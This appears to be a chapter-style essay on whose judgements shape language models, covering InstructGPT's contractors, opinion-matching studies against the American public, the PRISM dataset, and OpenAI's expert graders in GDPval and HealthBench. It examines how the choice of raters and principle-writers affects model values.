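Companies that build language models have had to choose whom to learn from on a far larger scale than any carmaker. A language model first learns to continue text from a huge amount of writing, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it to imitate answers that people have written for training, and to produce answers that people rate highly. Neither of these later steps is strictly IRL, because imitation involves no reward function and raters judge the model's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. But developers still have to decide whose answers and ratings to use, so they face the same choice of reference group.

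Some researchers apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to large language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the field from this point of view. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, present PARED, a method that learns an explicit reward from expert-written answers alone. A simple program learns to tell the experts' answers from the model's own using a small set of features that describe a whole answer, and answers that look more like the experts' earn more reward. The researchers report that PARED improved both a model that had already imitated examples and one that hadn't, and that a single model could learn to adapt its answers to different audiences. People can inspect a reward built from a few features more easily than one spread across a neural network.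 But the method rewards resemblance to whoever wrote the examples, and if the features leave out accuracy, a fluent but false answer could score as well as a true one.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail the people hired to help train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that does what users ask. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts. A second program, the reward model, learned from the rankings to score each answer, on the assumption that the raters were Boltzmann-rational with $\beta$ fixed at 1.

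To get the job, candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, and write good replies to delicate requests. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. To some extent the test measured skill, such as noticing that a joke will hurt someone. But it scored candidates against the researchers' own labels, so it also favoured people who shared the researchers' sense of what is offensive, and would have marked down a candidate for noticing an insult that the researchers had missed.

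The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high for such a complex task. A second set of contractors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening increased agreement.

As with the drivers at the crossing, we can't tell from these rates whether the contractors held different views or shared one standard and sometimes misapplied it. Because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so the training data would usually not even show that contractors disagreed.

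In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to particular people, not to human values in general. They name the contractors, themselves (who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases) and OpenAI's customers (whose requests made up most of the prompts). For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

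Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

To measure the effect of changing the people, Ouyang and colleagues also divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. This is direct evidence that it mattered little which members of the team supplied the ratings. The experiment didn't test the effect of using a different team, because all five groups had come through the same selection and worked for the same researchers.

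The unscreened contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened ones did. That is reassuring, but it mainly shows that InstructGPT was more competent. GPT-3 often failed to do what the user had asked, and people with very different values can agree that this is a fault.

The contractors' instructions may have mattered as much as who the contractors were. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to reverse that priority in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore reward a useful but risky answer during training and reject it during evaluation, without any change in their values. Ouyang and colleagues say that the effect of different instructions on the finished model needs more study.

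Other developers also screened for skill. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), developers expect the people who label their data to be well educated and to have excellent English. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, adds that agreement can stay low despite screening. These requirements make sense for judging English prose, but they also affect whose values the model learns. For example, an English test would exclude a retired farmer in Bangladesh who speaks only Bengali, so the model would not learn from his views on how to treat the elderly.

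### Matching the American public

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the answers of nine language models with those of the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and recorded how much probability each model gave to each answer. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, the match between two sets of responses is

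$$1-\frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the smallest average number of steps along the scale needed to turn one set into the other. A perfect match scores 1. If 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, a model that gives those probabilities scores 1. A model that always says yes scores only 0.6, although it sides with the majority.

These are some of the scores for two OpenAI models, averaged over the questions. OpenAI trained davinci only on internet text, and trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback as well.

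| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The model without feedback matched moderates and people on low incomes best, while the one with feedback matched liberals and people on high incomes best. The model with feedback still matched liberals less well than the one without, by 0.053, but the match with very conservative people fell by twice as much.

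All the scores fell, partly because text-davinci-003 stopped reflecting the variety in people's answers. On most questions it assigned over 99% of the probability to one option, and it assigned over 99% to approving of President Biden. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers on contentious topics were close to the most common ones among liberals and moderates, and did not reflect the disagreement within either group.

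InstructGPT's training formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which makes A's score about 1 higher. Training maximises the score minus a penalty, with a weight of 0.02, for moving away from the version of the model that had only imitated examples. If we ignore a term that preserved the model's general language skills, the optimal policy multiplies that earlier version's odds of A over B by $e^{1/0.02}=e^{50}$. Real training stops short of this optimum, but it pushes the model towards giving the majority's answer every time, like the car that always took the best-scoring action at the crossing.

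Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's later models best matched the answers of groups that resembled InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and well educated. Almost none of the contractors were 65 or over, an age group whose answers all nine models matched poorly. But the researchers say they can't conclude that the contractors explain the pattern, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data and workers behind its commercial models.

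There are further reasons for caution about the raters' influence. Half of the contractors who answered the survey were Southeast Asian, while the polls covered only Americans. The researchers' instructions, or their screening for contractors who agreed with them, could have moved the model's answers in the same direction. Feedback also didn't have this effect on every model. One that AI21 Labs had trained with feedback still matched moderates and people on low incomes best. To measure the raters' influence, someone would have to train the same model on different groups' ratings, as the cooking-game experiment did with two groups of players.

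Users could not easily undo the mismatch by prompting. When Santurkar and colleagues told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, most matched that group somewhat better, but the gaps between groups remained.

### Changing who does the choosing

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much wider range of people. In late 2023, 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Beforehand, they rated how important various qualities were in a language model. Most agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 for each. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. A developer may therefore be able to ask almost anyone who reads the language well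 whether a reply is fluent, but whom the developer asks matters more for replies about abortion or religion.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. The model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance, because Kirk and colleagues also found that random samples of 100 people disagreed a good deal about which of the top ten models was best.

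They then tested what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew panels at random from the American participants, took the model each panel rated highest on average, and looked at how the rest of the population had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly. All-male panels tended to choose worse models for everyone else. Panels of 100 white participants seemed to do better on average for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off.

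No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

Kirk and colleagues measured these effects by changing who the judges were, so their results are stronger evidence than the resemblance between OpenAI's models and its contractors. But the panels chose among finished models, and nobody trained a new model on their ratings. The results therefore show that the choice of judges can change which product a company releases, but not how much it changes a model during training. The participants were also all English speakers recruited through an online work platform, so even this sample left out most of the world.

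### Doctors, lawyers and other professionals

As models began to do professional work, OpenAI looked for people who could judge its quality. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which experts hired by the company based on their own work. Each expert needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. On average they had worked in their field for 14 years, and their former employers included the law firm White & Case, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Department of Defense.

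For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. This is slightly below the rate among InstructGPT's contractors, though the professionals were judging much longer and more difficult work. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a human. In about 23% of these second ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work.

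The selection process tested competence and reliability. A lawyer with 14 years' experience can tell whether a lease protects the landlord who is paying for it, but a lease can do that and still be unfair to the tenant. The graders were fellow professionals, not the people affected by the work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations on economic grounds too, picking those that had the highest total earnings within each large sector of the American economy and that people do mostly on computers.

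Professional standards, like the driving examiner's, have some moral content. Experts who rated the seriousness of GPT-5's failures put about 3% of them in the worst category, which included insulting a customer and recommending fraud. A model that learned from these judgements would learn some ethics as well as professional skills, but they would be the ethics of each profession, including any habits that outsiders object to.

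Doctors had a different job in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, where they wrote the criteria for marking the replies. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 conversations, some written by machine. For a later version based on clinicians' real chats, OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example, over three phases.

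Doctors' own replies have sometimes scored lower than models' replies on criteria that doctors wrote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, but the replies they wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newest models outscored the physicians. If that result holds up in practice, developers have less reason to collect doctors' own replies and more reason to ask doctors what a good reply should contain. Doctors would still have great influence through the criteria they write. By giving marks for telling a patient the full prognosis, for example, they would settle how frank a reply should be, which the nurses on a ward may disagree about.

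*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that the identity of the physician doing the marking explains just 2.4% of the variation in judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. The criterion itself explains 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depends on the particular case. So few doctors were consistently strict or lenient, and replacing one with another would probably not change the marks much overall. Two doctors could still disagree often about individual cases, and we can't tell from the low figure what would happen if patients did the marking.

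Some of the disagreement came from missing information, as it did with the intensive-care records. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance to about 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But these categories explained only about 3% of the total variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained and could include differences in values.

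GDPval and HealthBench are tests, so they show whom OpenAI trusts to judge its models, not whose examples the models learned from. The judges can still influence training if developers train their models to score higher on these tests. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that training models to be more thorough would improve the models' results on GDPval.

OpenAI mostly discloses evidence of these professionals' skill, such as years of experience, former employers and the number of countries in which they have worked. A patient cannot learn from these facts whether the physicians favour frankness, or how they weigh a family's wishes against the patient's. InstructGPT's survey covered only 19 contractors, but it included their age, nationality, ethnicity and education, which at least help outsiders guess whose views are missing.

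### From demonstrators to authors of principles

Developers can also replace some human judgements with written principles. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic's researchers described in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses the list to criticise answers and choose between them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents about how their models should behave. Outsiders can't easily tell how far principles and machine-written examples have replaced human demonstrations, because developers describe their tests in more detail than their training data. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the use of synthetic data was growing, and that the cost of human feedback encouraged developers to simulate people with language models.

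Models also do some of the grading. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to compare pieces of work as their experts would. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They don't consider it a full substitute for the experts. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 does the scoring, and The Decoder reports that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. Developers who use such graders still have to choose people, because the GDPval grader imitates the experts OpenAI hired and GPT-4.1 applies criteria that 262 physicians wrote.

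Even professionals' work may now be partly AI-generated. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 further professional tasks, each with one piece of work by an expert alone and another by an expert using AI. A developer who used the AI-assisted work as demonstrations would be training a model on an earlier model's habits as well as the experts', and would need the unassisted work to tell them apart.

When developers replace demonstrations with principles, they have to choose who writes the principles instead of who gives the demonstrations. InstructGPT's contractors were already partly following principles set by others, since the researchers instructed them whether to put helpfulness or harmlessness first. Outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, but the people who write it need moral authority more obviously than demonstrators do, because they are stating how a machine should treat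 people, and skill at drafting does not give them that authority.

Companies can involve the public in writing the principles, as Anthropic has experimented with doing. Kirk and colleagues asked each of their 1,500 participants to describe how a language model should behave, and common themes included accuracy, professionalism and avoiding harm. But people may want something different once they see the results. In that study, what participants had said was important was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply, though the design of the task may explain part of this. A developer could therefore build two different models from the same participants, one using their principles and the other using their ratings.
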